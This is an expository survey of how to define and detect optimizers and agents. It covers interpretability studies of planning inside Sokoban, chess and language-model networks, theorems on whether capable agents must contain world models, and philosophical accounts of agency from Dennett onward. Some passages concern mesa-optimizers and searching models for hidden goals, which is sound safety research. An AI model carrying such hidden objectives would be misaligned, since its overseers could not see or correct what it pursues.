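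A toaster doesn't qualify under this proposal, because its heating elements are of little use for anything except making toast. It does meet Flint's definition, since the bread ends up brown however it sits in the slot. The proposal resembles Flint's idea of retargetability, but measures a change by the length of its description rather than its physical size.

A reader objected that a chess program full of rules about chess would be hard to convert to draughts. The proposal's author replied that if the program contains a search, one could save work by keeping the search and replacing the rest. A harder case is a program with a separate trick for every objective and a switch to choose between them. This program meets the definition but might not do anything we would call optimizing. The author was willing to accept this, because a system that could do so much would be worth detecting anyway.

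An earlier version of the definition also required the system to already do unusually well on some objective. The current version drops this requirement so that people whose plans backfire still count. Without the requirement, a blank computer seems to qualify, because adding a short search program turns it into an optimizer of almost anything. The definition also doesn't identify the system's current aim, though a good place to look for it is the part one would change to redirect the system.

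### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In 2019 the definition was hard to test on trained networks because researchers could see little of what happened inside them. Some of the clearest evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether the player would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes did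 much better than similar classifiers that saw only the board.

The predicted pushes formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving.

To test whether these plans caused the player's moves, they used levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity to represent the long route. Changes to the last layer made the player solve the level by walking the long way in 98.8% of cases, and by pushing a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

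In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each holding a grid of numbers that matches the board, and 59 of them store planned paths. When the researchers stopped these 59 from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

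The network's weights extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, and if two paths for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers understood this mechanism well enough to make a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4.

The researchers conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, and that this network is one. It fits the search part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition well, because it builds alternative paths and rejects some. Whether it has a stored objective, as the definition also requires, is more doubtful. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values in the path channels don't fall as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the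 target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one. They regard the path values as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. But the preference for short paths isn't part of any stored score, so someone who looked only for a stored objective would miss it.

This work comes closer to Filan's test than probing does, because it includes reading the weights. But the researchers still relied on watching the network play to find out what its channels represented.

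### When a network finds the right move and plays another

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves to a separate search program. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network also looks ahead by itself. It represents later moves in a winning line, and interfering with these representations changes how likely it is to choose the right first move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end, and repeated Jenner's tests on them. The look-ahead still worked, and probes could identify the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved.

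The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favour safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

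So a network can contain a look-ahead that finds the right answer, and a measure of success that agrees with that answer, and still do something else. Looking ahead along one line may not count as searching through options, but a full search could have the same problem. The definition requires a search to exist but barely specifies how much of the behaviour the search must control. Hubinger and colleagues had noted that they were only assuming that search leads to coherent objectives, and that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

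The answer also depends on whether one considers the network alone or the full engine. With enough time, the full engine finds the right move in forgotten puzzles because its search program can correct the network's first choice.

### Language models that plan a word ahead

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a rhyme at the end of a line doesn't prove that the model planned it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation, in which the model chooses a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. Predicting the word from the model's earlier activity doesn't prove planning either. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is very predictable but plans nothing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes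 places where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from places where swapping in activity from another rhyme changes what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later and to write something suitable before it. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that a representation of "rabbit" in the model controlled both the last word and the words leading up to it.

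Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that would be "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off its representation of the coming word made it do worse. Strengthening that representation in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters corrected many of their mistakes, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

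The results for couplets were less clear. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers strengthened a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it in about 40% of cases. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old ones had. The models therefore planned forwards but showed little sign of planning backwards. *What's the plan?* (2026) used similar methods on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that these methods altered both kinds of planning.

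Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these abilities are piecemeal. A model may plan for "an accountant" but not for a rhyme, because it uses different mechanisms for the two and learns first whichever helps more in training. If so, the question of whether a language model contains a search may have no single answer, and researchers would have to ask it separately for each task. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" also differs greatly from a lasting objective. Hanna and Ameisen suggest looking for hidden goals by tracing what causes broader actions, such as refusing a request, instead of what causes single words.

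All these experiments concern planning that the model doesn't write down. Models that reason in text can propose an answer, check it and try another. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a search in which the language model guides what to try next. Part of that search takes place in the text, so inspecting only the network's weights could miss it.

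## Does successful behaviour prove that a system contains goals and a world model?

Suppose that any system able to steer many different environments towards a target must contain a model of its surroundings, a representation of its goal and some way to plan. Behavioural and internal definitions of an agent would then pick out the same systems. Developers could also estimate how agent-like a system is from its test results alone, and would have less need to look inside its network, which is slow work.

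Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes this idea as a "pre-formal conjecture". Scott Garrabrant raised it in 2019, and it became better known through Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and a bounty Wentworth offered for progress on it. Altair then led a small team that tried to state the conjecture precisely, and described the result in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). He would like a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a model must have, based on its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. Nobody has proved such a theorem. Altair says a disproof would be just as exciting, and Dovetail notes that it could be good news, because it would mean a system can be reliable in many environments without being a dangerous kind of agent.

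### A table that copies an agent

A lookup table is a counterexample. For any agent, one can imagine a table that lists everything the agent might observe and the action it would take in each case. A machine that looks up its actions in this table behaves exactly like the agent but has no separate model, goal or planner.

Such tables get very large. If each button on the two-button machine now pays out at random, with odds that the player doesn't know, an agent could count how often each button has paid and press the one with the better record. This takes a few lines of code and some counters, however many presses there are. A table that copies the agent's behaviour needs a row for every possible sequence of results before each press. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 rows for ten presses, about a million for twenty, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, which no computer could store.

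Altair therefore proposes considering only systems whose descriptions are shorter than some limit. A short program that does as well as the table has to exploit some regularity in the table, and he hopes this regularity is agent structure. The limit can't be too strict, because no ten-line program does well at everything. Another option is to add environments until one produces a sequence for which the table has no row.

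But a size limit doesn't rule out simple tricks. The rule "switch buttons after two failures in a row" is even shorter than counting, and does fairly well without estimating any odds. If every environment is a maze without loops, a program that keeps to the left-hand wall will always get out. Altair expects agents to outperform such tricks when the environments are varied and the runs are long, but this still needs a proof.

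### The good regulator theorem

The theorem in Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", proves much less than the title claims. People still quote the title as if it settled the matter.

In the theorem, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the outcome's entropy. Suppose half of all days are cold and the rest are hot. Heating on a cold day or cooling on a hot one brings a room to 20 °C. Cooling on a cold day brings it to 5 °C, and heating on a hot day brings it to 35 °C. The best regulator heats on cold days and cools on hot days, so the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

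The main step of the proof shows that randomizing can't help. If the regulator sometimes gave a different response in the same state, the outcomes would either stay the same or become more spread out, so one fixed response for each state is enough. Conant and Ashby interpret this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system.

If the regulator had insulated shutters that kept the room at 20 °C in any weather, always closing them would also be optimal. That policy still assigns one response to each state, but it contains no information about the weather. Richens and Everitt (2024) make the same objection in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, and remark that "some imagination is needed" to get the usual lesson from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't involve goals in the ordinary sense, since a regulator that reliably froze the room would count as equally good.

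### Selection theorems

Wentworth uses the term "selection theorem" for the kind of result Altair wants. These theorems start from a process, such as training or evolution, that keeps only the systems that perform well, and derive what those systems must be like inside.

In 2021 he proposed a repair to the good regulator theorem in which the regulator stores what it observes in a memory and learns its task only later. Suppose a forecaster looks at the sky in the morning and writes a note. In the evening, someone offers a bet on rain, and the forecaster has only the note to go on. If the bet is always at even odds, the note just has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet could be at any odds, the note has to record the probability itself for the forecaster to bet as well as possible, because for any two mornings with different chances of rain, there is some bet that the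 forecaster should accept after one and refuse after the other.

Later theorems also work by varying the terms of a choice until the agent chooses differently. The point at which it switches reveals a probability that the agent must have taken into account.

### One goal in many environments

Richens and Everitt vary the environment and keep the agent's utility function fixed. The agent makes a single decision. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent how, and the agent has to choose well without further practice. The theorem assumes that the agent can do this for every intervention that changes individual variables, and for every random mixture of such interventions. It also assumes that no decision is best in all circumstances, and that the decision doesn't affect the environmental variables on which its payoff depends.

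Under these assumptions, an observer who knows the utility function can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices. The model covers everything that influences the agent's utility, and specifies which variables affect which others and how strongly. The only exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but not its average.

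For example, a commuter can drive, which is worth 1 on a clear road and −1 on an icy one, or take the train, which is always worth 0. She has to decide before she sees the road. We want to find *p*, the probability of ice if someone causes a frost. With probability *q*, an experimenter causes a frost and leaves the road alone, and otherwise the experimenter makes sure that the road is clear. The expected utility of driving is

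q(1 − 2p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 2pq

so the commuter should switch from driving to the train when *q* rises above 1/(2p). If she switches at 0.625, *p* must be 0.8. A similar test in which the experimenter prevents frost might give a probability of 0.1. The two differ, so frost affects ice. Simply observing that frost and ice go together wouldn't establish this, because they would also go together if ice caused frost.

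The proof repeats this test for each variable while holding the others fixed, working backwards from those that affect utility directly. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such intervention.

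The assumption that the decision doesn't affect the environment seriously restricts the result, because it excludes most of what people mean by steering. The assumption holds for a doctor who assesses patients' risks in an unfamiliar ward, but not for a thermostat or a missile. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

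### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

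The theorem assumes that for every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability *p*, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on its own results. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with a probability of 70%. The robot has to push it ten times, returning to the closed door after each attempt. It succeeds in either of two ways:

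- It turns left at the start, and the door then opens at most *k* times.
- It turns right at the start, and the door then opens more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence the door except by pushing it, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
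| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An observer who asks about each *k* in turn sees the robot switch from right to left at 7, without having to watch it push the door. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 0.65. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With a hundred attempts, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

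The estimate is less precise for a less competent robot. If its chance of success only has to be half the best possible, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. But for any fixed level of competence above zero, deeper goals make the estimate as accurate as one likes. Rare events are an exception in practice, because a small absolute error can still be many times larger than the event's probability.

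The result holds only for goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if it only has to bring about the right state on the next step. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices carry no information about how probable those effects are.

The researchers tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training increased from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error for goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents chose their actions using a model that the researchers had built into them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it isn't independent evidence that agents without a built-in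 model acquire one.

The theorem also applies only to systems that can take on many different goals, so it implies nothing about a tree, or about a missile that can pursue only one kind of target.

### Extensions from 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents to choose at random. The agent's chance of success must be more than half the best possible chance, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between left and right would always reach half, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomize. These goals offer a choice between two sequences, such as one failure or several successes in a row.

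Oddly, the extension to agents that can't see everything holds even if all states look identical to the agent, which would still have to know the transition probabilities. This is possible because the goals are defined in terms of the true states, so the agent can succeed by moving at random after its first choice, without ever learning that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were defined in terms of observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He also suspects that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, since moving at random takes a long time.

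*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of tests. Suppose one option has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. Choosing the worse one a tenth of the time lowers the overall chance from 80% to 74%, a relative loss of 7.5%. So an agent that loses no more than 7.5% must choose correctly at least nine times in ten. If the tests include enough clear-cut choices, an agent with a small average loss must therefore predict the better option in most of them.

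Nayebi shows that an agent with incomplete information must distinguish two histories in its memory if they call for clearly different predictions and the tests depend on the difference. This is Wentworth's point about the forecaster's note, with a precise allowance for mistakes. The requirement depends on the tests, since an agent need not remember a distinction that no test uses.

Even perfect transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose pushing the door and pulling it each work 70% of the time. These probabilities don't determine whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed. They fit both a door that is sometimes jammed both ways and one that always opens one way when it won't open the other. Nayebi proves that an agent's success on these tests can't, in general, settle such questions.

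### Where are the goals?

None of these theorems shows that a system stores a goal. In Richens and Everitt's theorem the observer knows the utility function in advance, and in the 2025 theorem the observer gives the agent its goals. Richens and colleagues describe their method as completing a set of three. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a model, and their method derives a model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of these to find the third, so they can't recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that even knowing the model wouldn't be enough to find the goal without assumptions about how the system plans.

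The theorems also don't rule out the lookup table. In the door example, the estimate comes from eleven answers, one for each *k* from 0 to 10. A table with "right" in its first seven rows and "left" in the other four yields the same estimate as the robot's answers, so by the theorem's standard it contains the same knowledge of the door.

The table doesn't have to be impossibly large either. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With ten attempts for each, about 22,000 entries would cover all the first moves that the proof needs, and another 400 could give the next step from any state towards any other. This table would be optimal on all those goals without calculating anything. Altair's size limit matters only if the system must also handle the full range of goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals in that range grows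 doubly exponentially with depth.

In these theorems, "contains a world model" means that the information is present and an observer could extract it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists, not that the system uses it, for example in planning. Dovetail means something stronger by agent structure. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* distinguishes a system whose choices happen to fit a utility function from an algorithm that maximizes utility "by construction", and reserves "utility maximizer" for the algorithm.

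Their method doesn't locate the model either, because it treats the agent as a black box, which is useful when a company keeps a network's weights private. But in *Defining agents*, Dovetail expects that detecting an agent would involve finding where it represents its world model and its values, which requires looking inside, as researchers did with the Sokoban player. Looking inside can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly may perform too poorly for the theorem to apply, while a probe of its internal activity could still find the model.

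## Is agency a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

The lookup table and the robot give the same answers about the door, so treating either as wanting to succeed predicts its behaviour equally well, whatever is inside. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, this usefulness justifies talk of beliefs and goals. He set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which concerns systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

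### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do:

- **The physical stance** uses the system's actual state and the laws of nature. It works well for a rock sliding down a slope.
- **The design stance** uses knowledge or assumptions about how the system is meant to work, often without a look inside. Anyone who has read the manual can predict when an alarm clock will ring.
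- **The intentional stance** treats the system as a rational agent and asks what such an agent would do, given its beliefs and desires. A chess player uses it to predict that a program will take an undefended queen.

If everything is physical, the physical stance could in principle predict everything, but nobody can work out a chess program's next move from the voltages in its circuits. The intentional stance is usable but less exact. Dennett estimates that in chess it usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty.

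*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett thinks we can settle this without asking whether the object really has beliefs. This makes beliefs sound like convenient fictions, but in *Real Patterns* (1991) Dennett tries to show that they are more than that. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points but belong in good descriptions of real forces. The centre of all the socks Dennett has ever lost could be defined just as precisely, but it would be useless to science.

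Dennett's main example is a picture of five black bars made from 900 dots, some of which random noise has turned the wrong colour. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the wrong dots may take fewer. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, the list has nine entries of about ten bits each. If a quarter are wrong, an efficient code for the list takes about 730 bits, which still leaves a saving. If half are wrong, the bars have disappeared and there is no saving. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

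Calling the picture "F" and sending that one letter doesn't compress it, because a code with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. The trivial utility function fails for the same reason.

Whether someone notices a pattern depends on their senses, their interests and how the data reach them. Hardly anyone would spot the bars if the same 900 bits arrived as a string of letters and digits. But the shorter description exists whether or not anyone notices the pattern. Dennett calls his position "mild realism" and places it between Jerry Fodor's view, that a pattern of beliefs must be a pattern of structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty's, that the pattern exists only in how observers see it.

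### When naming a goal saves words

Yudkowsky uses a similar test for optimizers in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the message needed to report what happened, and it should save more bits than the description takes. This prevents people from reading goals into arbitrary events. For example, a random-looking run of 30 coin tosses takes 30 bits to report. Saying that a mind wanted exactly that run saves nothing, because the description of the goal has to specify the run.

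Suppose a taxi ends each trip at one of 1,024 addresses, so that reporting a destination takes ten bits. Saying that the taxi has a driver who reliably gets where she wants to go might take 40 bits, and naming the railway station as her destination takes another ten. If every trip ends at the station, this explanation is 40 bits longer than a list of destinations after one trip, the same length after five, and 150 bits shorter after twenty.

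The second condition is that no description without goals works better, which excludes the bottle cap. A coin that always lands heads doesn't "want" to land heads, because "it always lands heads" fully describes its behavior. Likewise, we don't need goals to explain why a tram stops at the station where its rails end. But if people keep closing roads, they can still predict where the taxi will end up even though they can no longer predict its turns. According to Yudkowsky, this is when describing a system as an optimizer works better than explaining it mechanically.

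### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings and recorded its inputs and outputs. A "device" is a mapping from what the system has seen and done so far to the probabilities of its next output. An "agent" is described by the function it optimizes. One works out which actions are best for that function, and assumes that the agent takes one of them except for a fraction ε of the time, when it makes a mistake. The calculation has three steps:

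1. For each possible device, find the probability that it would have produced the recorded outputs. The average over all devices, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, is M_d.
2. Do the same for agents, averaging over goals and error rates, to get M_g.
3. Give devices and agents a starting probability of one half each and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses its move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. These two inputs have 24 combinations, which allow more than 10¹⁴ different deterministic devices.

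A short path shows where the numbers come from. Suppose the triangle moves right five times, each time having just moved right and with an empty cell in front of it. Suppose also that each move is the single best one for reaching the magenta balloon and a mistake for the other three goals. For an agent that wants the magenta balloon, averaging (1 − ε)⁵ over all error rates ε gives 1/6. The magenta balloon is one of four goals, so it contributes 1/24, or about 0.042, and the other goals add almost nothing. For devices, averaging over every way of dividing the probability among four moves gives 3! × 5! / 8! = 1/56, or about 0.018. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.018), or 70%.

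After twenty such moves it would be about 95%, although a puck sliding across ice would leave the same record. The figure is this high because the devices have no built-in tendency to keep moving in the same direction. They have to learn from scratch which of the four moves follows a move to the right, while the agents start with balloons to aim for. A class of devices that included simple inertia would do much better.

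The table gives results for five of the longer paths that Orseau and colleagues tried. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of M_d or M_g, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
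| Towards one balloon, then away to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the natural log of the probability is 6.85 higher for the agent explanation than for the device explanation. The agent explanation is therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable, so the probability of an agent is 944/945, or 99.9%. For the random path, the probability of an agent is 8%. The calculation also favored the device explanation for a triangle that followed the walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains its path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

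The fourth path counts as an agent's path only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the agent explanation's score worsens from 30.30 to 92.14, which is much worse than the device explanation's score.

This approach does not require an internal search. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

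Orseau and colleagues also consider using all computable devices, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. If there is no penalty for computing time, one can turn any agent into a device by adding a planning program of fixed length, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed that length. Penalizing devices for computing time removes this limit. But agents still face no penalty for planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping agents, for example by counting the length of a goal twice. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which explanation is penalized for the planning.

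### Predicting success without predicting moves

Abram Demski describes *Vingean agency*, which exists only for an observer who knows less than the agent. The observer, Bob, believes that the agent, Alice, knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can't predict what she will do, because if he could always work out her best move, he would be as clever as she is. But he expects her to do at least as well as the best plan he can think of. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

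Bob hardly needs to describe Alice's beliefs separately, since he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. If he knows that she wants cheese and she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. This is unusual, because most theories describe agents by both beliefs and goals.

If Bob learns enough to predict each of Alice's moves, her Vingean agency disappears. Demski says that ants have very little Vingean agency for him because he understands how they find the food in his house. He can still take a more naive view in which they just find it, which usually saves him effort. Demski places Yudkowsky's measure near the end of the scale where the observer, like Bob at first, can't predict each move. Flint's basins of attraction are at the opposite end, where the observer knows the whole system and can trace every path through it.

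### Does the agent vanish for someone who has the source code?

Daniel Filan considers this dependence on ignorance a serious defect because he wants people to be able to find optimizers by reading source code. Anyone who has the code can predict the program mechanically, so for them it would not count as an agent. Filan holds instead that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

One of Filan's readers argued that things seem like agents only until we understand them. Bubbles in boiling water grow, travel, split and die much as bacteria do, but nobody feels sorry for them, because we know how they work and can make more. Filan disagreed, because a program that runs UCB, a standard rule for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm, even though he can understand it down to the physics and reproduce it at will.

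A reader of *Vingean agency* didn't see why it should be a problem that agency disappears for an observer who can predict every action. Someone could predict that a helium balloon will rise by tracking every molecule, but this doesn't discredit the concept of density. Demski replied that the usual theory of agents has no counterpart to the link between density and molecules. Its main theorems describe an agent from the viewpoint of someone who already knows all its choices, which he compares to studying entropy without any notion of uncertainty. Another reader suggested including the observer's computing power in the definition, so that the same system could be an agent relative to a small computer but not a large one.

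The philosopher Robert Nozick put a version of the source-code objection to Dennett. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered that an alien who could compute every local chain of physical causes, but never took the intentional stance, would miss something real. The alien could predict each movement of a woman making tea, but might not notice that she would have used a saucepan if the kettle had been broken.

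This answer works better for Dennett's test than for Yudkowsky's. Dennett's test depends only on whether a shorter description exists, and learning the source code doesn't make a short description any longer. Yudkowsky's second condition fails because a system stops counting as an optimizer as soon as the observer finds a better way to predict it. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two explanations regardless of which one the observer knows. Their result still depends on the language used for the explanations and on how heavily computation is penalized, but anyone can state both in advance.

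Filan's view also has difficulties, because it requires specifying which mechanisms count. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object that very different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit of cheese, even within one system. A goal may also be partly outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault. The result is weak evidence against reading goals from mechanisms in general, particularly since other researchers have recovered detailed plans from the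 activity of the Sokoban player.

### Interpreting a mechanism as an agent

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from full knowledge of the mechanism, so the source-code objection doesn't affect them. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden, the agent gets partial information about it, and actions bring rewards. To interpret a machine as solving one, an observer assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states. The interpretation must pass two tests:

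- Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to the new state must be what Bayes' theorem gives for the old belief and that input.
- The machine's output in each state must be the best action for the belief assigned to it.

In their example, the machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the hidden world is in condition 1 and not condition 2. The machine gives output 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Suppose *m* is 0.5, so the output is 2, and the machine then receives input 1. Its internal rule for this case is

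new m = 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60)

which gives 0.648. In the decision problem, action 2 leaves the world in condition 1 with a probability of 1/2 if it was already there and 2/5 if it wasn't, so with *m* at 0.5 the probability is 0.45. Input 1 then has a probability of 0.9 in condition 1 and 0.4 in condition 2. By Bayes' theorem the new belief should be

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

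The two agree, and they do so for every other state and input. Nothing in the machine's rule mentions probabilities or a hidden world.

The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be true. An interpretation can pass even if the machine is attached to a world quite unlike the one in the decision problem. Biehl and Virgo therefore use "agent" for the system together with an interpretation, not for the system alone. We can calculate whether a given interpretation passes, but passing can be easy. For example, a rock that always gives the same output solves a problem with one hidden state and a reward for that output.

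McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how far this permissiveness goes when the observer looks only at behaviour. They prove that for every deterministic system, some combination of goal and environment makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The construction resembles the trivial utility function, since any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. They see this as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because no behaviour can be ruled out as an agent's. A defender can reply that such strange goals have long descriptions and so get little weight. But then the result depends mostly on the weights, and McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't yet rank one interpretation above another.

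Even a sensible system can fit several interpretations. Suppose a system cares only about succeeding at least once. Its first step has a 90% chance of success, which would put it in situation X. If the step fails, it ends up in situation Y. It can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would now bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. The system should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. One observer could describe it as certain that it is in Y, and another as thinking X much more likely but not caring what it does there. Both descriptions fit everything it will do from then on.

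### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments by whoever does the measuring. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and claim that each requires a choice:

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
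|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the world |
| Its actions come from within | The variables in a causal model | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | A rule for which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of doing so |
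| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but never changes itself |

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible. They offer neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof. The first condition may also be less troubling than the others, because people who disagree about whether the stick belongs to the person may just be asking about two different systems. Abel and colleagues recognize this and rest their case on all four conditions. They suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule for choosing the frames that predict or explain best.

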